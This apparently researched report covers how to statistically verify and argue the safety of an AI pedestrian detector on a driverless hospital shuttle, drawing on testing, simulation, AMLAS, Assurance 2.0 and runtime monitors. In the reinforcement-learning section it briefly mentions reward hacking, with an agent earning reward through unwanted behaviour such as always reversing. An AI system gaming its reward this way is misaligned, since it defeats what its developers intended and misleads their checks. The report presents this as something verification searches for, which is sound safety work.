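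Under these assumptions, a system whose network misses the sign in one image in ten would overlook a sign only about once in 20,000 taxi runs. This result depends heavily on the confirmation rule. If a single detection were enough, the network could miss the sign in 49% of images and still meet the limit. Such a system would give more false warnings, which Pai leaves to later work.

Pai also calculates that testers need at least 26,393 independent images. With that many, the chance that the measured miss rate differs from the true one by more than 1.2 percentage points is below one in 1,000. This margin is half the distance between the required 10% and the critical 12.4%. The formula works for any distribution and is therefore pessimistic, so fewer images could be enough under further assumptions.

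Pai acknowledges that the images in a taxi run are not independent. Pai defends the calculation only as a way to set requirements, and recommends that testers verify them with realistic sequences. This division is sensible, but the 10% requirement gives little protection by itself. In the worst case, the network either finds a sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12, so a network with a 10% miss rate would overlook one sign in ten, 500 times the limit. Testers therefore also have to count the signs that the whole system overlooks.

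### How many trials without a failure

Testers can calculate how many encounters they need from the chance that an inadequate detector passes by luck. If the detector fails in a proportion p of encounters, and the encounters are independent, the chance of no failure in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, testers choose n so that a detector that is just at the limit would pass at most 5% of the time:

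(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The last step works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. The table applies the result to the shuttle. Five shuttles drive 20,000 hours a year and have 200,000 encounters.

| What testers want to show | Trials without a failure | Time for five shuttles |
|---|---|---|
| The lidar fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters | 3,000 encounters | About 5 days |
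| The detector fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 encounters | 300,000 encounters | 1.5 years |
| The whole function fails less than 10⁻⁷ times per hour | 3 × 10⁷ hours | 1,500 years |

Testing the two sensors separately is a thousand times quicker than testing the whole function, but the results can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. Checking this assumption directly is hardly easier than testing the whole function. To show that the lidar fails in fewer than 1% of the detector's misses, testers need about 300 misses, and the lidar must work in all of them. If the detector misses one pedestrian in 100,000, collecting 300 misses takes 30 million encounters, or 150 years of service. Testers could collect misses sooner by staging difficult encounters with dummies in dark clothing, but the lidar's failure rate with these dummies may differ from its failure rate with the people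 the detector misses in service.

A detector that is good enough can also fail the test. One that misses one pedestrian in 200,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 encounters without a miss. One that misses one in a million has a 74% chance. If testers allow a single miss, they need about 474,000 encounters for the same confidence. They have to decide whether to allow it before they start, because extending the test after an unwelcome result increases the chance that an inadequate detector passes.

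### Why testing alone cannot reach very low rates

Two papers from 1993 explain why better statistics cannot remove the need for such long tests. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, examines the main ways of avoiding a very long test. One is to run many copies at once, but 100 shuttles driving day and night would still take 34 years to complete the 3 × 10⁷ hours. Another is to measure how the failure rate falls as developers correct faults, and extrapolate. This also takes too long, because each remaining fault causes failures less often than the last.

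The third way is to combine several programs written by different teams and assume that they fail independently. Experiments have found that such programs often fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody could establish how often this happens in a very reliable system without the same infeasible amount of testing. The shuttle's camera and lidar differ from each other more than two programs written for the same task do, but the manufacturer has the same difficulty in proving that they fail independently.

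Littlewood and Strigini concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that, without other evidence, a system that has run for t hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. After a faultless first year, the five shuttles would therefore have about a 50% chance of a faultless second year, which is far below the confidence the hospital needs. They also considered other evidence, such as a careful development process and experience with similar products, but found it too weak to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

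Both papers are about conventional software, but their arguments also apply to a trained detector because they rely only on counting failures. A shuttle may well meet its target failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, but its manufacturer cannot demonstrate this through test drives before it enters service.

### What earlier evidence can contribute

Bayesian inference combines test results with what assessors already believe. In its usual form, it requires a prior that assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. An assessor can rarely justify so much detail, and a slightly different prior can change the conclusion. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only one limited statement about the failure rate. Of the priors consistent with that statement, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

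Suppose that before the test, assessors have confidence θ that the detector misses at most one pedestrian in a million. They want to show that it misses at most one in 100,000. The worst case is that a good detector is only just that good, while a bad one is only just over the limit and therefore hard to expose. After n encounters without a miss, their confidence is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

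where ε is one in a million and p is one in 100,000. The number of encounters needed for 95% confidence depends strongly on θ:

| Confidence before the test | Encounters without a miss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 75% | 205,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |

Strong earlier evidence reduces the test by almost three quarters. Weak evidence saves nothing, and the first row is even higher than the 300,000 encounters of the ordinary test. (The two tests define 95% confidence differently. The ordinary one limits how often a bad detector passes, and the Bayesian one states how probable it is that this detector is good.)

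The earlier evidence must come from outside the test, and someone has to defend the number. This would be hard for the shuttle's detector. Learned components commonly make an error at least once in 1,000 cases, so an assessor would need a very good reason to claim 90% confidence in a rate of one miss per million. The target for the whole function would still be impractical to verify, because even with 90% confidence in a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, testers would need 8.3 million hours, or 415 years with five shuttles.

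### Functional trustworthiness

The calculations so far take for granted that the test encounters are a fair sample of the shuttle's future service. TÜV Austria, a certification company, and researchers in Linz have built an assessment method around this condition. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, require three things:

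- **A defined application distribution.** A written procedure explains how to draw one random case from the intended use. It must be clear enough for independent engineers to understand it in the same way.
- **Minimum performance based on risk.** The risk analysis determines which quantities matter and how good they have to be.
- **A valid statistical test.** Testers measure this performance on independent random samples that have had no influence on the development.

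For the shuttle, the procedure might be: "Choose a random minute from last year's timetable, excluding days with snow. Go to where a shuttle was at that minute, at the same time of day and in the same season. Record the next pedestrian who enters the road." The minimum performance is one miss in 100,000 encounters, and the test consists of 300,000 such recordings.

This is more exact than a written operational design domain, which does not state how often each condition occurs.

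Nessler and colleagues reject a fixed test set for certification. If every manufacturer knew that its detector had to pass on the same 300,000 recordings, information about those recordings would eventually influence the training. They want testers to draw the samples after training is complete. They also criticise rules that require representative training data, because developers may have good reasons to include extra images of rare cases, and only a test of the finished model can show whether it treats people fairly. In their view, the EU's draft AI Act required extensive documentation without setting a testable level of quality.

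Their paper lets testers draw more samples from critical conditions if a precise mathematical argument supports this. Suppose rainy evenings make up 5% of the shuttle's encounters, and testers take half of their 300,000 samples from them. If the detector misses nobody, they can claim that it fails in fewer than one in 50,000 of these encounters. With random sampling, they would have had only 15,000 such encounters and could have claimed only one in 5,000. But only 150,000 samples now cover the other 95% of encounters, so the upper limit they can claim for the overall miss rate rises from 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, and they would need more samples to meet the requirement.

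The method is now part of a commercial audit. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes TÜV Austria's audit catalogue, which also covers secure software development, ethics and data privacy. Audits of systems in use have found recurring mistakes, including test data that leaked into training and poorly defined application domains. The catalogue's publishers sell audits, so they have an interest in its success. But the three requirements follow from ordinary statistics, and a manufacturer could apply them without buying an audit.

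Nessler and colleagues go too far when they write that trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems differ "exclusively" in whether someone defined the domain precisely and tested on it. They acknowledge elsewhere that random samples do not measure the risk of deliberate attacks, since attackers choose inputs that the distribution would hardly ever produce. For example, a random sample of encounters is unlikely to include a vandal with a laser.

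### When use drifts away from the sample

The main objection to the method is that the distribution changes after the test. For example, the shuttle will operate next year, but its developers sampled pedestrians last year. Rueß and Burton point out that a shifting domain can produce conditions that nobody considered during design. Nessler and colleagues themselves call such shifts an unsolved problem for certification, and Schweighofer and colleagues list missing controls for drift as a common mistake.

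A small change can be enough. Suppose the detector misses exactly one pedestrian in 100,000 during the test. A new type of electric scooter then becomes popular, and the detector misses one scooter rider in 1,000. Once scooter riders make up 2% of encounters, the overall miss rate is:

0.98 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.02 × 10⁻³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁵

The detector has not changed, but it now misses three times as many people as allowed. The five shuttles would have about six misses a year instead of two, and the operator might need many months to notice the difference. The operator could notice the scooters much sooner, because the shuttles would meet about eleven of them a day. An operator who monitors what the shuttles encounter can therefore react before there are enough misses to prove that something is wrong.

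If developers respond to drift by retraining the detector, the old test no longer applies. Nessler and colleagues consider it possible to allow a small number of controlled updates before a new assessment, but they do not say how large an update may be. If every update needed another 300,000 encounters on the road, the manufacturer could release one only every year and a half.

### What simulation can add

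A computer can run encounters much faster than five shuttles can. If a simulated encounter lasts five seconds, 100 computers working at normal speed can run 300,000 of them in about four hours. Even the whole function's target of 3 × 10⁷ hours, which contains 300 million encounters, would take 1,000 computers only 17 days. In simulation, testers can also repeat an encounter exactly, change only the colour of a coat, and send a simulated child into the road without endangering anyone.

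The simulator's accuracy limits what a simulated test can show, however many encounters the test includes. Suppose glare from headlights on a wet reflective coat always blinds the detector, and this happens in one encounter in 50,000. If the simulator does not reproduce the glare, the detector can pass 300 million simulated encounters and still miss twice as many real people as allowed.

Testers can check a simulator by staging the same encounters on a track and comparing the results. But this comparison also has a limited sample. If the simulator and the track agree in all 500 encounters, the testers can be 95% confident that the two disagree in fewer than 0.6% of such encounters. That limit is 600 times the miss rate they want to demonstrate. A simulator is therefore more useful for finding weaknesses, which testers can then confirm on the track, than for proving a very low failure rate.

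In October 2026, ISO published PAS 34506, its first specification for judging whether a simulation is good enough. According to *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* (Highways News, November 2026), no internationally agreed method existed before it. The specification assesses a virtual test environment at three levels: how well it performs, how its developers built it, and how testers use it. A simulator that performs well can still give misleading results, for example if testers use it for snow when its developers have checked it only for rain.

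ISO (2026) applies the specification to two kinds of set-up. In an open-loop test, the detector receives recorded or simulated images, and its output does not affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, the simulated shuttle brakes when the detector reports someone, which changes the next image. An open-loop test is enough to count misses, but testers need a closed loop to find out whether a late detection still leaves time to stop. ISO's draft gave examples ranging from a software-only simulation to one that includes a real vehicle.

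Two new United Nations rules for automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, require manufacturers to combine evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and to show that their test environments are credible. PAS 34506 can support this evidence but does not replace the requirements of the regulations, according to Highways News.

The specification excludes the validation of individual models, such as sensor models. For the shuttle, that validation matters most, because whether the simulation exposes the problem with the reflective coat depends mainly on how well its camera model reproduces glare. The manufacturer needs separate evidence for this. It also needs evidence that the simulator models how dark fabric reflects both visible and laser light, because only then can the simulator reproduce the shared failures of camera and lidar.

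### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Driving in real traffic provides the missing realism, and some driverless fleets have now covered enough distance for a comparison with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), a study by Waymo researchers, compares the company's driverless taxis up to January 2025 with human drivers in the same cities and on the same types of road. The taxis had 96% fewer injury-causing crashes between vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). They also had fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and this difference was statistically significant.

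The interval is narrow enough to conclude that the taxis did better at intersections, but the same distance is too short to conclude much about deaths. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers in the United States. At this rate, the expected number of deaths in 56.7 million miles is about 0.6, and the chance of none is 54%, so a fleet's record of no deaths over that distance would be almost no evidence that it is as safe as human drivers. By the rule of 3 / p, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than theirs.

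Such comparisons also depend on which collisions are reported and on driving conditions. Human drivers do not report every minor collision, whereas operators of driverless vehicles in the United States have to report many of theirs, so a simple count can make driverless vehicles look less safe than they are. It can also make them look safer than they are if they avoid difficult roads or bad weather. ISO has approved work on a technical specification, TS 25536, to recommend good practice for assessing the safety of automated vehicles after they enter service.

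The shuttle's manufacturer could use little of this evidence directly. Waymo's taxis have different sensors and software and drive much faster. A crash rate also depends on how other people react, so it leaves out cases where a vehicle failed to brake and a pedestrian jumped aside. The distance is also short by the standards of functional safety. At an average of 15 miles per hour, 56.7 million miles take about 3.8 million hours, an eighth of what the shuttle would need for its target. A fleet's software changes over that distance, so part of the record comes from versions no longer in use.

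### An international failure rate for AI in vehicles

Every manufacturer currently has to derive its own limit for a detector, and these limits may differ widely. A project led by China is meant to provide a common starting point. The Chinese broadcaster CRI reported in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026) that China's standards administration had approved the project's start. Experts from China and the United States lead it jointly, and others from Germany, France and Japan take part.

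Li Bo, a researcher at China's institute for automotive standards, told CRI that automated driving may have at most one failure in 10,000 operating hours. The standard is meant to divide this rate among the AI subsystems in different scenarios and to set requirements for model design, datasets, hardware, backup systems and diagnosis. According to CRI, existing international standards on AI safety in vehicles offer only general principles and guidance.

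One failure in 10,000 hours is a thousand times the shuttle's limit and ten times the upper limit of SIL 1. If Li meant dangerous failures, the figure would be far too high, since a city with 1,000 vehicles driving ten hours a day would have one every day. It is more reasonable if it includes every time the AI fails and a backup system has to step in. The standard will have to define what counts as a failure, because the definition determines how strict the figure is.

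Manufacturers can at least test whether a system meets this figure. Five shuttles could complete the necessary 30,000 failure-free hours in a year and a half. Setting one limit for the AI alone and a stricter one for the whole vehicle would resemble the division between the shuttle's detector and its lidar. It would also have the same weakness if the AI and its backup failed for the same reasons.

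ISO has related work under way. Work on TR 25026, a technical report on ways to measure AI safety in road vehicles, began on 2 June 2026, according to DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. On 7 October, ISO registered the second part of its planned series on AI in road vehicles. This part is meant to set general requirements for any kind of AI, with details of particular methods left to later parts. The records of these projects mention neither a Chinese lead nor a numerical failure rate.

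Dividing a failure rate among scenarios, as Li proposes, can expose some people to much more risk than others, even if the total stays the same. Suppose the shuttle spends 10% of its hours driving on rainy evenings. It could fail 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour on those evenings and 5 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour in other conditions, and still average 10⁻⁷. But a nurse who crosses the road after a late shift in the rain would face eleven times the hourly risk of a visitor at noon. To protect the nurse, the standard would have to limit the failure rate in each scenario as well as the total.

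## Building the assurance argument during development and keeping it valid

By the end of development, the shuttle's manufacturer may have a hazard analysis, thousands of labelled images, a simulation study and 300,000 test encounters without a miss. An assessor must then decide whether this evidence shows that the detector is good enough. In an assurance argument, the manufacturer states what it claims about the detector, under which conditions the claim holds, and why the evidence supports it. When the claim is about safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control among the fields whose standards or regulations require one.

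### The parts of an argument

The top of the argument for the detector might look like this, with illustrative figures:

- **Claim:** The detector misses at most one pedestrian in 100,000 while the shuttle can still stop.
- **Context:** The shuttle drives on the mapped route at up to 15 km/h, in daylight or street lighting, and in nothing worse than light rain.
- **Assumption:** The lidar stop fails at most once in 1,000 encounters, independently of the detector. (Otherwise, one miss in 100,000 is too many.)
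- **Reasoning:** The claim holds if the data cover the route, the trained model passes an independent test, and the model works equally well on the shuttle's own computer.
- **Evidence:** A report on the images, the results of 300,000 encounters, and a repeat of some tests on the shuttle.

Developers turn each step of the reasoning into a smaller claim until every claim has evidence directly below it. Many draw the result in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of symbols for claims, reasoning and evidence. A GSN diagram makes it easy to spot a claim with nothing below it, but not a weak step in the reasoning. For example, the 300,000 encounters support the top claim only if they resemble those the shuttles will have in service. The manufacturer has to state this resemblance as a separate claim and support it with the procedure testers used to choose the encounters.

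Arguments for different detectors have much in common, so engineers reuse them as patterns with blanks to fill in. Paterson and colleagues warn that this can be dangerous if the pattern does not suit the new system. For example, a pattern for a driver-assistance camera might include the assumption that a driver is watching the road, which would be false if a manufacturer reused the pattern for the driverless shuttle.

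### Six stages from scope to deployment

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, provides assurance argument patterns and a process for filling them in. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published the first version in 2021 as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Teams work through six stages while they develop the machine learning component, and return to earlier stages when a later one reveals a problem. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system and reports 34 resulting pieces of safety evidence.

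| Stage | What it produces | Property it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component; descriptions of the system and its surroundings | Safety of the whole vehicle |
| 2. Requirements | The same requirements in terms that developers can train and test for | Accuracy and robustness |
| 3. Data | Data requirements; separate data for development, internal tests and verification | Robustness, and fairness if the requirements cover different groups of people |
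| 4. Learning | The trained model, a log of design decisions, internal test results | Accuracy; the log supports transparency |
| 5. Verification | Results on data the developers have never seen, and sometimes formal proofs | Accuracy and robustness |
| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions, and tests on the final hardware | Reliability in service |

AMLAS covers these properties only as far as they affect safety, so the manufacturer would need another argument about leaks of camera footage.

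Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a car that must obey stop signs. During scoping, engineers consider the car's speed, its brakes and the number of signs it will encounter to work out what its object detector must achieve. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, and the detector must place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. If the 95% is an average over all signs, a detector that misses one sign in twenty in every frame could still comply.

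In the second stage, the team translates these three requirements into a single requirement that the mean average precision be at least 0.90. This measure combines recall and precision over all confidence thresholds, so a detector that finds only 90% of the signs but never reports a false one can score 0.90, even though the original requirement was to find 95%. AMLAS requires the team to check, through expert review or simulation, that a detector meeting the new requirement also meets the original ones, and a careful check would catch this gap.

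The detector must also reach 0.90 under different levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage. With three or four levels of each, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The third-stage data must include every combination that can occur, so the team might need 86,400 images at 50 per combination.

Paterson and colleagues call this kind of coverage completeness. It is one of four criteria for the data, along with relevance, accuracy and balance. In their example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the team has to remove signs that British roads do not have. The team also finds too few images of heavy rain and adds artificial ones.

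Verification data need not be balanced. They should include a disproportionate number of difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light, to help testers find the detector's weaknesses. Testers cannot use these data to estimate how often the detector fails in ordinary use, because that requires a random sample.

During the learning stage, the team trains many candidate models and picks the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. A separate team then verifies it. The car's computer needs a lighter software library than the one used in development, and this library stores the network's weights less precisely. The model in the car therefore differs slightly from the verified one, so in the last stage the team repeats the tests on the car's hardware.

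### When the system learns by trial and error

AMLAS assumes that a component learns from labelled examples, as the shuttle's detector does. A future shuttle might instead learn when to brake through reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and receives a reward for good results. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, July 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, which adapts AMLAS to this kind of learning.

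The scoping stage stays the same. In the second stage, requirements apply to sequences of actions, because a single action is hard to call safe or unsafe by itself. The third stage changes the most. The team writes plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of collecting three datasets. The simulator replaces the data, so it has to be accurate and cover the operating conditions. In the fourth stage, developers record the reward function in their log. Later stages include a search for reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through unwanted behaviour, such as always driving in reverse.

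Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones. The verification team tested it from random starting points and then from points close to the obstacle.

| | Requirement | Random starts (500 trials) | Starts near the obstacle (250 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal before its energy runs out | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
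| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hits the obstacle | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the general test but failed the targeted one on two counts, so Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the third stage. Even the pass was doubtful. With 500 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the 60.8% success rate runs from about 56% to 65%, so the true rate could be too low. The second requirement also limits the time on each mission, and some missions could have taken 40 steps even though the average was 15.5.

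The paper defines code 2 as a collision and code 3 as reaching the goal, but its formulas for the model checker, a program that verifies properties mathematically, swap the two codes. As written, the formulas require the vehicle to crash on at least 60% of its missions. The reported results suggest that the team checked the intended properties. However, a proof supports a requirement only if the formula expresses it correctly, and the AMLAS pattern for verification includes a justification that the formula matches the original requirement.

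### What applications have found

Teams have applied AMLAS in medicine, aerospace and road transport. One used it on the "AI Clinician", which recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. According to Paterson and colleagues, the first two stages were the hardest, because sepsis is so uncertain that doctors, developers and safety engineers first had to agree on which treatments would be unsafe. The developers of the pedestrian brake also stressed context, safety requirements and repeating the stages. A third team completed a full argument for a wildfire alert system around two hazards, missed fires and false alarms.

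These findings show that teams can carry out the process and that it leads them to consider requirements early. None of the findings comes from comparing a team that used AMLAS with one that did not, so they do not measure how many dangerous faults the method prevents. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating the method, and consider it an open question how to define precise metrics for the safety requirements and how to justify the data criteria on safety grounds.

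*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) adds that producing the evidence takes a lot of effort, that teams have few tools to automate the work, and that the method focuses on the period before release.

### Rules for road vehicles and aircraft

AMLAS is guidance that a manufacturer can choose to follow. Standards bodies and regulators have their own documents on the same subject:

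| Document | Subject of the argument | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI elements in a road vehicle | Principles for an argument that each project writes itself |
| UL 4600, an American standard | A whole fully automated vehicle | A guide to developing the safety case |
| EASA's learning assurance | Learned components in aviation | Objectives for each step of development |

One clause of ISO's PAS 8800 is about assurance arguments and covers their context, the categories of evidence, the roles of numerical targets and qualitative reasoning, and how to evaluate the finished argument. An annex gives an example structure. Chance and colleagues describe UL 4600 as a guide to safety cases for fully automated vehicles. The shuttle's manufacturer could use both, with the PAS 8800 argument about the detector as one branch of a safety case that also includes the brakes, the doors and the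 operator.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) starts from the development process. Conventional aviation software follows a V-shaped sequence, with requirements and design on the way down and verification on the way up. *CoDANN II* (2021), a follow-up report by EASA and the company Daedalean, explains that a 2020 report turned the V into a W for machine learning. Developers set requirements, prepare data, train the model and verify the learning process. They then implement the model on its final hardware and verify it again. The two verification steps correspond roughly to the last two stages of AMLAS.

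The operational design domain connects these steps. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that the domain also guides the choice of training data. For example, if the shuttle's domain includes light rain, the developers need training images of light rain and evidence that the detector works in it.

An auditor can check a list of objectives more easily than a manufacturer's free-form argument. But a manufacturer could meet every objective without explaining why meeting them makes the risk acceptable. A free-form argument has to include this explanation, and its quality depends on the people who write and review it.

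In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that the effort should match the risk. A software tool may need no qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. On this principle, a program that labels pedestrians for the shuttle would need qualification if the developers relied on unchecked labels, but not if people checked every label.

EASA's AI rules are still proposals. It published the first, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. This proposal sets out detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal is due to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

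The first proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1 on EASA's scale) or cooperates with them (Level 2). At Level 3, AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time. An aircraft system comparable to the shuttle would probably be at Level 3, because the shuttle's operator cannot react within half a second. On 3 June 2026, EASA published draft guidance on Level 3 and on reinforcement learning, and gave the public ten weeks to comment.

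### Doubts that need an answer

A manufacturer that argues that its own shuttle is safe has a reason to look for supporting evidence and overlook other evidence. Chen and colleagues observe that engineers sometimes draw a GSN diagram to document decisions they have already made. The easiest claims to include are then those that existing tests happen to support, so a tidy diagram can hide confirmation bias.

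Confidence in an argument is also hard to quantify. If the shuttle's argument depends on 20 independent claims and assessors are 99% confident in each, the chance that all 20 are true is about 82%. But the 99% is a judgement, and in practice claims are rarely independent, since one badly chosen dataset can undermine several of them.

Assurance 2.0, a framework by Bloomfield and Rushby, addresses both problems. It limits the reasoning to five kinds of step, which Chen and colleagues call building blocks:

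| Building block | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Concretion: make a claim more specific | "Safe for pedestrians" becomes "fails to brake less than 10⁻⁷ times per hour" |
| Substitution: replace a claim with an equivalent one | "Works on the shuttle's computer" becomes "works on an identical computer in the laboratory" |
| Decomposition: divide a claim | One claim about daylight and one about street lighting |
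| Calculation: derive a number | Multiply the failure rates of the detector and the lidar |
| Evidence incorporation: connect a claim to evidence | The test report supports the detector's miss rate |

A "side claim" has to justify the step. For the multiplication, it would state that the detector and the lidar fail independently, which is the weakest point in the shuttle's argument. A reader might overlook this assumption in a spreadsheet, but the assurance argument requires separate evidence for it.

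The framework counters confirmation bias mainly with defeaters, which are recorded reasons why a claim might be false. The team must either answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. For example, if someone objects that the test contains too few wet evenings, a count of the encounters may refute the objection. If someone objects that a black coat could make both camera and lidar miss its wearer, a track test may confirm it, and the manufacturer then has to add a thermal camera or change the claim. Nobody can rule out that a new kind of scooter will appear, so the team would have to accept this risk and watch for new scooters.

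Assurance 2.0 also draws on confirmation theory, which concerns how strongly evidence supports a claim. Passing a test is strong evidence that a detector is adequate if an inadequate one would probably fail. A detector that misses one pedestrian in a million has a 74% chance of passing the 300,000-encounter test, and one at the limit of one in 100,000 has a 5% chance, so the better detector is about 15 times as likely to pass. In a test of 3,000 encounters, their chances of a flawless result are 99.7% and 97%, so such a result hardly distinguishes the two.

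The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would change the verdict. No one can be sure of having reached it, because the doubts considered depend on who was asked to think of them. Independent reviewers would help, particularly if the manufacturer rewarded them for finding flaws. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the framework is still weak at measuring confidence, managing the remaining doubts and countering confirmation bias in practice.

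Their own contribution is a template for finding the claims. They applied it to a self-driving vehicle with end-to-end AI, in which a learned system handles the whole task from sensor data to driving. One of the paper's authors works at Wayve, which develops such systems. The template divides the vehicle's life into requirements, verification and validation, and the period after deployment, and each of these into steps. For each step, the team considers six factors borrowed from manufacturing: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment.

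When the team collects the shuttle's images, these factors could lead it to ask who labels the images, which camera it uses and in which season it films. The template makes it harder to forget a whole category, but it cannot guarantee a complete argument, because a team can list rain and darkness under "environment" and still not think of reflective coats.

Language models may be able to suggest what is missing. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) refers to several attempts to use them to generate assurance cases or defeaters. Generating defeaters seems safer, because a pointless objection only wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, whereas a plausible but false argument could get an unsafe shuttle approved.

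### Monitors that watch the detector

The argument's context and assumptions may stop being true after release. Some changes, such as mud on the lens, happen within seconds, and a program that monitors the detector while it runs can respond to them.

One kind of monitor compares each input image with the training data and raises an alarm if the image is too unfamiliar, for instance because ice covers the lens. However, unfamiliarity does not reliably indicate danger. A woman carrying a cello may set off the alarm even though the detector finds her. The detector may also miss a man in a dark coat without any alarm, because the image looks much like the thousands of empty roads in the training data.

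Another kind of monitor checks the output against a rule. In October 2025, Yang and Wang tested one on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator (*Taming Silent Failures*). The rule required the detector to report any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 difficult runs, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule 31 times with no outward sign of failure. The monitor detected 29 of these failures (93.5%). It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs and used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector.

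Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is wide, from about 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang calculate that the false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% of runs. If one run corresponds to one encounter, a shuttle with ten encounters an hour might still stop needlessly about every three hours.

In both missed failures, the detector labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang propose an additional rule that a pedestrian must never get the label "statue". A simulator has data on which figures are pedestrians, but on the road the monitor would need another source for this information, such as a thermal camera. Chance and colleagues list designing such a reference, called an oracle, among the unresolved problems of checking systems in operation.

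The monitor was more successful when the detector lost a pedestrian in the glare of a low sun. It raised an alarm because the detector had been tracking the pedestrian a moment earlier. It could not have done so for someone the detector had never found.

An alarm is useful only if the shuttle can respond safely. Yang and Wang suggest stopping, switching to a simpler backup or continuing with reduced performance. Slowing to walking pace would often be the shuttle's best first response, because it shortens the stopping distance without stranding the passengers.

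Other problems emerge over months and need people to find them. Paterson and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer that, in use, revealed a hazard its designers had not identified. The system could correctly recognise cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue on its map. A monitor for wrong diagnoses would not have detected this error, and the team returned to its original hazard analysis after discovering it.

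### Indicators tied to claims

An operator can check the argument itself by attaching a measurement and a threshold to each important claim or assumption. Such a measurement is a safety performance indicator. The shuttle's might include these, again with illustrative values:

| Claim or assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 100,000 | Pedestrians for whom only the lidar stopped the shuttle | 5 in a year | Suspend approval of the detector and investigate |
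| The test encounters resemble those in service | Share of encounters with electric scooters | 1% | Collect scooter images and test again |
| The camera supplies ten images a second | Images received per second | Below 9 | Slow to walking pace |

A general count of complaints or breakdowns would be less useful, because a high count would not show which part of the argument had failed.

The first indicator measures the claim directly, but it is slow. A detector at the limit would miss about two people a year, and would reach the threshold of five by chance in about 5% of years. A detector that missed three times as many people would reach it in only about 70% of years, so the operator could run an inadequate detector for a whole year without an alarm. The indicator also leaves out people whom both the detector and the lidar missed. The scooter indicator doesn't measure misses, but it would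 give an earlier warning.

### Approval after a change

If the developers retrain the detector on scooters, the parts of the old argument that cover the hazard, the required miss rate and the checks on the old images still hold, but the test results no longer apply. PAS 8800 therefore treats retraining, revalidation, re-approval and redeployment as one sequence. It also provides for periodic re-evaluation of the whole argument, even if nobody has changed the AI.

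Replaying recordings of earlier encounters is much quicker than a full new test, and a new miss would be a clear warning. But the recordings contain hardly any scooters, which were the reason for the change. The manufacturer would have to record new encounters with scooters and keep some of those recordings from the developers.

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose a way to decide when a system needs a new evaluation. They treat an approval as a region B that contains all the states covered by certification, and measure how far the current state S(t) lies outside it:

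Δ(t) = inf ‖S(t) − b‖, over all states b in B

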